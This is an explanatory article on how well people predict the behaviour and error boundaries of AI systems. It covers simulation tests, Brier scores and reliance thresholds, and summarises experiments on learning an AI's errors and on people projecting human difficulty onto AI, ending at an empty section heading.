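# How accurately people predict the behavior of AI systems they work with

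## What it means to predict an AI system, and how predictions are scored

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system come to expect that it will answer some questions well and others badly, and that it will keep behaving much as it has before. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning study where these expectations come from and how often they are right. Accurate expectations matter most when the system gives advice and a person makes the final decision.

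*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital doctor who works with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The classifier estimates whether a patient will soon be readmitted and recommends for or against a costly outpatient program. The doctor looks at the patient and the recommendation, accepts or overrides the recommendation, and later learns the outcome.

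This doctor can try to predict the classifier's output, meaning whether it will recommend the program for this patient. She can also try to predict whether that output is correct. If the hospital replaces the classifier with a system that acts on its own, booking appointments and writing to patients, she will want to predict its next action.

Being good at one of these predictions does not make someone good at the others. Suppose the doctor has noticed that the classifier recommends the program for every patient over 80. She can then predict its output for these patients perfectly without knowing whether the recommendation is right. A colleague may know that the classifier is unreliable for patients who stop taking their medication, because the electronic records omit that fact, but be unable to predict what it will recommend for any of them. In a yes-or-no task, predicting the output and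 predicting its correctness are equivalent only for someone who already knows the right answer and so has little need of advice. Bansal and colleagues separated the two in an experiment in which workers learned when a simulated adviser erred but had no way of learning the task itself.

An agent is harder to predict than a classifier that chooses between a few labels, because the agent can take many different steps. A programmer may correctly expect a coding agent to fix a bug but not foresee that it will change a configuration file while doing so. A forecaster can make the question manageable by assigning a probability to one event, such as "the agent will delete a file before it asks for permission".

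### Mental models and error boundaries

Such predictions rest on a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which psychologists call a mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, traces the concept to the 1940s and describes mental models as simplified pictures people use when a system is too complex to understand fully. *Building Shared Mental Models between Humans and AI for Effective Collaboration* (Kaur, Williams and Lasecki, 2019) summarizes three functions that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave mental models: they contain a person's beliefs about the system, link the features the designer intended to those the user perceives, and let the user anticipate the system's output. The third function matters most for the study of prediction. A mental model can be useful even when it is wrong. Norman's example is a person who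 presses "clear" on a calculator many more times than necessary, a habit that works even though the idea behind it is false.

An error boundary divides a system's inputs into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function f that takes an input x and the system's output h(x) and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" otherwise. In their hypothetical example, the hospital classifier errs for older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure, and is right for everyone else. The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates the patients the classifier recommends for the program from those it does not.

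The doctor's idea of the error boundary can be too wide or too narrow. If she distrusts the classifier for all older patients, she will override good advice. If she distrusts it only for older men with high blood pressure, she will accept bad advice about older women. She also bases her idea of the boundary on the features she can see, which may differ from those the classifier uses. If two patients look identical to her but differ in the data, the classifier's failures will seem random to her.

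Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. The 2022 review follows Norman in distinguishing the user's model of a system from the researcher's model of the user's model, and only the latter is published. People's introspection is not fully reliable, and asking about a mental model can change it. For example, someone asked how trustworthy an AI is may become more skeptical of it. Prediction tests avoid part of this problem because they compare what a person expects with what the system does.

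### Simulation tests

In a forward simulation test, a person predicts a system's output for a given input. Hase and Bansal ran such tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) with 32 undergraduates and two small neural networks. One network labeled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct label and the network's output. They then predicted the output for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back at the examples.

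When a system is usually right, people can easily score well on such a test by knowing the subject, even if they know nothing about the system. The review network labeled about 81% of its test excerpts correctly, so a participant who could tell a good review from a bad one would have scored about 81% on those excerpts by giving the true label every time. Hase and Bansal prevented this by making the network's correct and incorrect outputs equally common among the test cases, so that giving the true label scored only 50%. On this balanced test, participants averaged 70% before they received any explanation of the network's workings.

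In a counterfactual simulation test, a person sees a system's output for one input and then predicts its output for a changed input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that a language model had answered. In one example pair, the first question is whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second is whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants saw how the model, which the researchers called a "robot", answered the first question, and they guessed its answer to the second. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer even if they thought a different answer was correct.

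A small change to a question often leaves the answer the same, so people can score well on this kind of test by simply repeating the first answer. Hase and Bansal chose their changed inputs so that the output stayed the same half the time, and their participants averaged 63% without explanations. Researchers must also decide whether people may skip a prediction when they cannot tell. The formal definition in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets an observer skip a follow-up if the first answer gives no basis for a guess. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input so that nobody could get a high score by answering only the easy items.

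### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how sure the person was. If the doctor instead gives a probability that each recommendation is correct, we can assess two qualities of her judgment.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the doctor says "80%" about fifty recommendations and forty turn out right, she is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. A doctor who says 95% for every recommendation that proves right and 90% for every one that proves wrong discriminates perfectly, although her calibration is poor. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, a doctor who always says 60% is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate.

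The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (p − o)² over all cases, where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an AI system completes six of ten tasks. A forecaster who gives every task a 90% chance of success is off by 0.1 on each of the six successes and by 0.9 on each of the four failures. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, and their average over the ten tasks is 0.33. A forecaster who says 60% every time has squared errors of 0.16 on the successes and 0.36 on the failures, for an average of 0.24. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so the first forecaster does worse than someone who claims to know nothing.

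The gap between 0.33 and 0.24 comes from poor calibration. When a forecaster gives every case the same probability p and a share b of the cases succeeds, the Brier score equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b). With b at 0.6, the second term is 0.24 for any forecast. The first term is 0.09 for the forecaster who says 90% and zero for the one who says 60%. To score below 0.24, a forecaster must discriminate between tasks that succeed and tasks that fail. A third forecaster who gives 80% to five of the tasks, four of which succeed, and 40% to the other five, two of which succeed, scores 0.20.

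| Probabilities given to the ten tasks | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every task | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every task | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five tasks, 40% for five | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The last column gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

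Calibration can improve without discrimination improving. One example comes from an AI model's confidence in its own decisions, rather than from people's predictions about it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. The model's raw confidence averaged 97%, but only 53% of the decisions were correct. Rescaling the confidence values removed the overconfidence and lowered the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271, but the AUROC, which measures discrimination, barely changed (0.644 before, 0.623 after). The rescaled Brier score was still worse than the 0.249 that would have resulted from assigning 53% confidence to every decision.

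The share of right answers can hide such differences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), language models forecast events from a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 69.3% of 300 questions and Kimi-K2 on 67.1%, but their Brier scores were 0.227 and 0.347, because Kimi-K2 was far more overconfident.

### The break-even threshold

A probability is useful when it informs a decision, such as whether to rely on a system's output. Reliance means acting on the output instead of overriding it, as the doctor does when she enrolls a patient because the classifier recommends it. Whether reliance is worthwhile depends on how likely the output is to be correct and on what is at stake.

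Bansal and colleagues paid workers 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from the adviser, took away 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and left the balance unchanged if the worker overrode it. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, accepting it earns on average 4p − 16(1 − p) cents, or 20p − 16. This is above zero, the payoff for overriding, only when p exceeds 16/20, so the break-even threshold is 80%.

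In general, if overriding pays nothing, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. It is 50% when the gain and the loss are equal. The threshold is higher if overriding pays something because the person can do the task alone. For example, a sure 2 cents from overriding would raise it from 80% to 90%. A skilled person should therefore require a higher chance that the same adviser is right than a novice does.

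Under this rule, the forecaster who says 90% accepts all ten answers, gains 24 cents on the six correct ones and loses 64 on the rest, for a net loss of 40 cents. The one who says 60% overrides all ten and earns nothing. The third also earns nothing, because the five answers rated at 80% are exactly at the threshold, and accepting them gains 16 cents and loses 16. If a wrong answer costs only 8 cents, the threshold drops to 67%. The third forecaster then earns 8 cents, the second still earns nothing, and the first loses 8. A better Brier score increases earnings only if it leads to better decisions about which answers to accept.

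### Why ratings of trust and understanding fall short

Much of the research on people and AI collects ratings instead of predictions. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found behavioral measures in only about 26% of the studies it covered. Questionnaires suit trust because it is an attitude, but reliance is behavior, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers who treat the two as one variable risk measuring the wrong thing.

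Trust ratings carry some information about behavior. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, they accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far participants followed the AI's recommendations. But people can also be swayed by an AI whose advice they say they are unlikely to follow. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and showed them the correct answer each time. In a fifth conversation, the model argued against the student's own answer, and 61% of the students switched to its position. The researchers chose questions the students felt unsure about, so chance alone would have produced roughly 40%. Afterwards, the students rated their likelihood of following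 the model's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

Reliance doesn't directly measure prediction either, because the same expectation can lead to opposite behavior when the stakes differ. A person who thinks an output is 60% likely to be correct will sensibly accept it if an error would do as much harm as a correct output would do good, but override it if an error would do four times as much harm.

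Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared how well people think they can predict a system with how well they actually do. They developed a six-item questionnaire, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and gave it to 200 people who also had to predict the outputs of a program that labels text by sentiment. Participants who felt more able to predict the program were right more often, while those who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. But when the researchers made the program behave more randomly, participants predicted it less accurately without rating it as less predictable.

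People's ratings of their own understanding have a similar weakness. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found that people's sense of understanding an AI model shrank once researchers examined their understanding. Asking people to state the system's rule in their own words is stricter, but it tests something other than prediction. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify patterns in time series, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

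## How people learn from experience where a system fails

People who use a system repeatedly can work out where it fails from the successes and failures they see. Bansal and colleagues studied this learning in a game that let the researchers choose exactly which cases the AI adviser would get wrong.

### The assembly-line game

The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to identify defective objects on a simulated assembly line. The objects differed in features such as shape, color and size. For each one, an AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. After each choice, the worker saw the result and the change in pay. With the payoffs given earlier, accepting broke even when Marvin had an 80% chance of being right.

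Bansal and colleagues chose at random which objects counted as defective, so workers could earn a high score only by learning which ones the AI system, Marvin, got wrong.

Each version of the game had 25 workers, who earned about $20 an hour on average. The researchers discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who had not taken the task seriously, which left about 19 workers per version. But some of the excluded workers may have tried to learn the pattern and failed, so the published results probably overstate how easily the whole group learned.

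The workers who remained improved with practice. The researchers compared the workers' average earnings in each round with those of an ideal player who knew Marvin's error boundary. The gap was wider in rounds where Marvin erred, and it narrowed as the game went on.

One worker's choices show how this happened. Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its color. Early in the game, the worker accepted Marvin's recommendation about a small red circle and lost 16 cents. She then started overriding Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its advice on small blue ones, and lost money on several of them. Later she overrode Marvin on small blue circles too, but made another mistake on a small red one. After that loss, she overrode Marvin on all small circles and made the best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

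Her early rule, "small red circles", was too narrow, which Bansal and colleagues call over-fitting. A worker can also over-generalize, for example by distrusting Marvin on all small shapes. In this game, over-fitting was the more expensive mistake. She lost 16 cents each time she wrongly trusted Marvin on a small blue circle, while an overcautious worker would have missed out on only 4 cents each time she needlessly overrode Marvin on a small square. The researchers inferred the worker's rules from her choices rather than asking her to state them.

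### Parsimony, dimensionality and stochasticity

Bansal and colleagues varied three properties that they expected to make Marvin's errors easier or harder to learn.

An error pattern is more parsimonious when it takes fewer conditions to describe. "Marvin errs on red squares" is one combination of two features, so it is more parsimonious than "Marvin errs on red squares and on small circles", which takes two combinations. Workers earned more when one combination described all the errors. Because some features are easier to notice than others, the researchers gave different workers equivalent rules, such as "blue circles" in place of "red squares".

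A longer description sometimes raised the score. When the errors all fit a single combination of features, workers earned more if the combination included more features, such as "small red circles" rather than "small circles". The researchers attribute this to the errors being more specific. If each feature has two equally common values, small circles make up a quarter of all objects and small red circles only an eighth. Scores in the game can therefore rise because there are fewer errors to avoid, even if workers understand the errors no better.

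Dimensionality is the number of features each case has. Earnings generally fell as the number of visible features grew. This may be because workers had to find the right rule among more possibilities. Three features with two values each allow 12 rules that combine two features, such as "small circles" or "red squares", while ten such features allow 180.

An error boundary is stochastic to the extent that the description fails to separate errors from successes. If the hospital classifier always errs for young patients with low blood pressure and is right for everyone else, its error boundary is not stochastic at all. If it is right for one in ten of those young patients, the boundary is somewhat stochastic. This can happen because the outcome is partly a matter of chance, because the designers kept the system simple and accepted errors in some borderline cases, or because the user cannot see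 a relevant feature.

To test the effect of randomness in Marvin's errors, Bansal and colleagues set the probability that Marvin erred on an object that did not fit the description and the probability that it erred on one that did. In the condition written (0, 0.85), for example, Marvin was always right about objects that did not fit and wrong about 85% of those that did. The table lists the four conditions and adds a worker's average earnings from accepting Marvin's advice, calculated from the payoffs.

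| Condition | Errors on objects that do not fit | Errors on objects that fit | Average result of accepting: does not fit | Average result of accepting: fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| (0, 0.85) | 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| (0, 0.7) | 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

When Marvin erred only on objects that fit the description, the share of workers who made the best choice rose to 100% during the game. Learning was harder when the errors were less regular. In the (0, 0.7) condition, Marvin was right in more rounds than in the stricter conditions, yet fewer than half of the workers trusted it.

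In the (0.15, 0.85) condition, where errors fell on both sides of the boundary, the share of workers who chose well barely improved from about 50%. There was still a pattern to learn, since for 85% of the objects, a worker who knew the description could have correctly predicted whether Marvin was right.

One likely reason is that individual errors became less informative. When errors occur on one side only, a single error can disprove a rule that is too narrow. The worker who suspected only small red circles could tell that her rule was incomplete as soon as Marvin erred on a small blue one. But if errors can occur anywhere, the error on the blue circle might be a stray one, and she would need many more examples to know whether her rule was incomplete.

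The payoffs may also have contributed. In the (0.15, 0.85) condition, accepting advice on the safer objects earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. Workers who overrode all the advice gave up little, so they had less reason to look for the pattern. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the difficulty of learning the pattern.

Few studies have directly compared error patterns. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, still described little prior research of this kind almost seven years after *Beyond Accuracy* appeared in October 2019. The timing of errors may matter as well as their pattern. In a study of 364 people, Šabanović and Kapadia (2025) varied whether a classifier's errors came at the beginning, at the end or at random points in a sequence. They found that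 timing and severity affected trust, but they did not measure whether people could predict the next error.

### Planted failures in StarCraft

A worker in the assembly-line game could only accept or override Marvin's advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which players could also change the situation that caused the AI to fail. The experiment was part of a program on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

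The researchers paired people with an AI helper in a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft 2, in which soldiers called marines fight waves of enemies. The participants had played StarCraft 2 for 50 to 100 hours. They could choose when to use the helper, which the researchers had deliberately made perform badly in about a third of the waves. In certain situations, it stopped attacking and only moved toward the enemy. For example, it did this whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

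Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after an experimenter guided them through explanations of its actions and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad behavior. Afterwards, they were better at recognizing when the helper would fail, used it more selectively, and performed better. Many also learned to avoid its failures. For instance, a player could use her own units to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the helper kept fighting.

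Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement in mental models or performance among players who received no explanations. The planted failures followed fixed rules, and the published example needs only two conditions, but a StarCraft player sees many things at once, including the position and health of every unit, and has little reason to check whether the number of marines is odd. High dimensionality was more of a problem here than low parsimony. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell whether experience alone taught players nothing or the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

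Some players also formed wrong ideas that were hard to correct. Several called the AI "terrible" after a few failures and were reluctant to use it, although it did well in about two-thirds of the waves. This kind of over-generalization is harmful because people who stop using a system also stop seeing where it succeeds. Other players saw elaborate tactics in simple behavior, such as attacking the nearest enemy. Druce and colleagues suspect that experience with commercial games contributed to these mistakes, because developers design the AI in those games to behave as players expect.

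### Errors with no short description

In both experiments, researchers wrote the error boundary themselves, so it was certain to have a short description. The error boundary of a system trained on data may not have one.

Druce and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game where the player marks off areas of a board while dodging enemies. The agent usually completed most or all of the first level and appeared to evade enemies on purpose. The researchers then made small changes, such as removing enemies, marking part of the board as already visited, or starting the player somewhere else. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even when the new board was no harder. The researchers concluded that the agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. Someone who had only watched it play well could not have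 foreseen these failures.

A small game-playing agent of that period reveals little about the abilities of current language models, but whether errors form groups matters for them too. *Teaching People LLM’s Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) points out that if a language model's errors are scattered across many small types, people will have too many types to remember, and each will apply too rarely to be useful.

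People also learn more slowly when errors are rare. If small circles make up a quarter of all objects, a worker sees about 12 of Marvin's errors in 50 rounds. If a system instead erred on one case in 50 and had ten equally common kinds of error, a user would see each kind about once in 500 cases, and might need several examples to recognize it.

Written questions pose a further difficulty because they don't come with a list of features. A worker who sees a small red circle knows to consider its size, color and shape. Someone who asks a language model for legal advice could classify the question by its length, its subject, the country concerned, the age of the relevant law or other properties, so the task's dimensionality has no obvious limit.

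People can still use a rough rule, such as "the model often gets long calculations wrong", but a short rule for a complicated boundary will usually miss some errors and flag some correct answers. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that making an error boundary more parsimonious might also make it more stochastic. Someone using a short rule is then in a similar position to workers in the (0.15, 0.85) condition, who had trouble learning even though a simple description separated most errors from most successes. The researchers suggest that users might cope with somewhat more complex boundaries if they had a scratchpad that recorded and summarized the errors they had seen.

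More explanation may not be enough when a system behaves in many different ways. Before the experiment with planted failures, Druce and colleagues tried a more complex StarCraft scenario that required a more sophisticated AI. They had about an hour with each user and concluded that this was too short to explain the AI's many behaviors to people without a background in AI.

### Tasks without immediate feedback

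Marvin's workers found out within moments whether they had chosen well, but the hospital doctor has to wait, perhaps 30 days, to learn whether a patient returns. Even then, the outcome may mislead her, because if the classifier correctly predicts that a patient will be readmitted and the outpatient program then keeps him healthy, the prediction will look like a false alarm. A more effective program produces more of these apparent false alarms, which makes it harder for her to learn from the patients she enrolls.

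To test how much feedback matters when people take advice from language models, Jones and colleagues told some participants the correct answer after each of their five conversations with a model. With feedback, participants followed the advice 67% of the time if the model had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of model were equally persuasive. The 61% mentioned earlier comes from an experiment that ended on a question the student felt unsure about, but later experiments ended on one the participant had answered with high confidence.

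Participants tended to rely heavily on the models from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of errors. Without feedback, they had little such evidence. Their task was easier than that of Marvin's workers, because they only had to notice whether a model was always right or always wrong. Learning which questions a model gets wrong would require more information, and five conversations gave participants little time to do either.

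When people get no feedback, those who know the subject well can sometimes judge the advice themselves. Jones and colleagues cite research in which people learned to discount bad advice from human advisers without being told the answers, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. The questions in their own study made this difficult. In a preliminary test, 90 students averaged 47% on these two-option questions, slightly worse than guessing. The results therefore apply more to people who seek advice on unfamiliar subjects than to experts who can check an answer.

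Few experiments give people a good chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. A typical study gave participants 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and did not tell them the correct answers. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. In the other studies, people may therefore have performed poorly partly because they had little chance to learn, and not only because they lacked ability.

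Human–AI teams did somewhat better in studies with feedback than in those without it. Berger and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.34 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. This is weak evidence that feedback helps, partly because none of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to. The researchers also examined individual decisions in three studies, where participants learned to side with the AI when it performed better than they did, but only if the task gave them informative signals. Berger and colleagues add that feedback is of limited use when it is delayed or noisy, or when people cannot see the features that predict the outcome.

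Longer experience does not necessarily make up for this. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) describes an earlier study in which people spent six weeks with a system that predicted when their managers could be interrupted. The participants abandoned some of their initial misconceptions, but the structure of their mental models hardly changed.

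## Why people expect AI to struggle where people struggle

People have expectations of an AI system before they see it succeed or fail. Some of the StarCraft players probably expected their helper to behave like the AI in commercial games. Someone without such experience may rely on what they know about other people, and assume that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. This assumption, called human projection, affects people's first predictions and how much they conclude from each success or failure.

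### How a single answer changes an estimate of ability

Test designers use a formal version of the reasoning that people apply to each other. Item response theory gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability that the person answers correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and 95% if it is three units above.

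Suppose a teacher knows that a new pupil is either strong, with an ability of 1, or weak, with an ability of −1, and thinks both equally likely. She gives the pupil one problem. If it is easy, with a difficulty of −2, a strong pupil fails it 5% of the time and a weak pupil 27% of the time. A failure is almost six times as likely to come from a weak pupil, so the chance that this pupil is strong drops from 50% to 15%. If the problem is hard, with a difficulty of 2, a strong pupil fails it 73% of the time and a weak pupil 95% of the time. Because both usually fail, the teacher learns little from a failure, and the chance that the pupil is strong drops only to 43%.

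Solving a hard problem, by contrast, is better evidence of ability than solving an easy one. The last column of the table gives the pupil's chance of then solving a problem of medium difficulty (0).

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Chance of solving a medium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Fails the easy problem | 15% | 34% |
| Fails the hard problem | 43% | 47% |
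| Solves the easy problem | 57% | 53% |
| Solves the hard problem | 85% | 66% |

This reasoning works only if the same problems are hard for strong and weak pupils alike. If an AI system's failures are unrelated to how hard people find a problem, a failure on a problem people find easy is no worse a sign than any other failure. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that for two of ten images, an image classifier had low confidence while people were fairly sure of their answers. Ten images are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

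### Predictions about ChatGPT's answers to math problems

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI as the teacher reasons about her pupil. They gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren, and measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. In August 2023, they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

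Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that this holds for AI in general, and ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model. Difficulty concordance, or how often a model fails on the tasks that people find harder, is a separate question for newer models. The old model was useful for the experiment because anyone who relied on human difficulty to predict its performance would predict incorrectly.

The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Neither group heard about the other. Each participant solved ten problems and stated the probability that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

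On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was close to its true success rate. But they predicted about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. For every 10-percentage-point increase in difficulty for people, predicted success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for people. The predictions about ChatGPT were still of some use in telling which problems it would solve, but much less informative than the predictions about people.

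To describe how strongly someone projects, Dreyfuss and Raux use a weight λ between 0 and 1:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

The flatter slope for ChatGPT could mean that people project only in part, with λ below 1, or that they project fully but expect ChatGPT to be better at math. Higher expected ability can flatten the slope because, in the item response formula, raising the difficulty from −1 to 1 lowers the chance of a correct answer by about 46 percentage points for a solver with an ability of 0, but by only 22 for a solver with an ability of 2. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT, so higher expectations probably explain part of the difference.

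Participants also drew conclusions from a single answer much as the teacher does. They predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and revised their prediction. Their estimates rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one.

The effect was about twice as strong for successes. Each 10 points of human difficulty added 1.6 points to the rise after a success but reduced the fall after a failure by only 0.8 points. One explanation Dreyfuss and Raux consider is that people also look at how similar two problems are. People always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant.

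### Sixty choices between a person and an AI

A single answer is limited evidence, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment that gave participants far more. For each of 60 math problems, participants chose either a random person or an AI to solve it, saw whether their choice succeeded, and earned a small bonus if it did. People had a success rate of 78% on the easy half of the problems and 23% on the hard half, while the AI's rate was 66% on both. At the end, participants decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind. It was best to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI.

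Someone who projects fully cannot reach this decision. If two solvers face the same difficulties, the formula gives the one with higher ability a better chance on every problem. So such a participant who sees the AI beat people on hard problems will conclude that it is better on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that this person settles on using the AI for everything or for nothing. Someone who uses it for nothing can continue that way indefinitely, because they never see it succeed.

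The researchers tried to weaken projection by changing how they presented the AI. One group saw an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% of the 59 participants gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. The best decision was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

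Giving the AI every problem would yield an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 from the best decision. The mistake was also easy to make, because if a participant tried the AI on 15 easy problems and people on the other 15, the AI would look at least as good as people about 30% of the time by chance. Some participants would therefore have overused the AI even without projecting. Chance doesn't explain why the Morgan group overused it more often, since the success rates were the same in both groups. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

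These figures come from the second of two samples. In the first, with 150 and 159 participants, the black box also reduced overuse, but people did not make the best decision more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants misjudged which problems were hard for people. In the second sample, participants were told whether each problem was "grade school" or "high school" level. So the evidence that a less human-like presentation leads to better decisions comes from 117 people who had this extra information.

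### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also expect AI to share their sense of which questions are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the stored question closest to the parent's and shows its answer. People have checked all the stored answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

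The researchers recruited 905 people who had young children or were expecting or trying to have a child. Each saw three useful answers from real conversations, followed by two useless ones. Half the participants saw useless answers based on misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have had, and the other half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless.

Participants lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy after both reasonable and strange mistakes, but the drop was 80% larger after the strange ones. They then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. This last difference is weak evidence because it amounts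 to roughly 15 people against 6.

Both kinds of mistake came from the same chatbot, so the participants who saw the strange ones were wrong to think it less accurate. But their conclusion was understandable, because a person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably not be a good adviser, and the participants had little reason to think Dewey worked differently.

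People also expect AI to make the choices that people would make. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. The average prediction was substantially closer to the human participants' average choice than to the model's.

### One general ability or several

The item response formula gives each solver a single ability, but people may think an AI system is good at some subjects and bad at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined this by fitting item response models to people's judgments of a teammate, to infer how able they thought the teammate was and how difficult they thought the questions were for it.

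The 203 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either a person or an AI. The researchers picked language models that were about as accurate as the human teammates on each topic.

Participants who never learned the true scores expected a human teammate to beat them by 0.8 points per set and an AI teammate by 3.0. Those who saw both scores after every set adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI teammates about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 points above.

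Participants noticed that a teammate's ability varied by topic. A model with four separate abilities predicted their later estimates better than a model with one. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. When the less accurate AI teammates did worse than expected, participants lowered their estimates on all four topics, including math and video games, where their estimates were already too low.

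Other results from this experiment fit human projection less well. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they expected less of a human teammate but hardly changed their estimate for an AI. Kelly and colleagues compared a model in which the teammate faced the same difficulties as the participant with one in which the teammate's difficulties were separate. The first model fitted judgments about human teammates better, but the second was slightly better for judgments about AI.

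Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement with Dreyfuss and Raux. Their participants judged math problems one at a time, and the problems ranged from one that everybody solved to one that 92% of people got wrong. Kelly and colleagues asked for one estimate per set of 12 questions, which averages out much of the variation in difficulty. In both studies, people's expectations of AI followed human difficulty less closely than their expectations of other people did.

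### Errors on easy tasks and the decision to use AI

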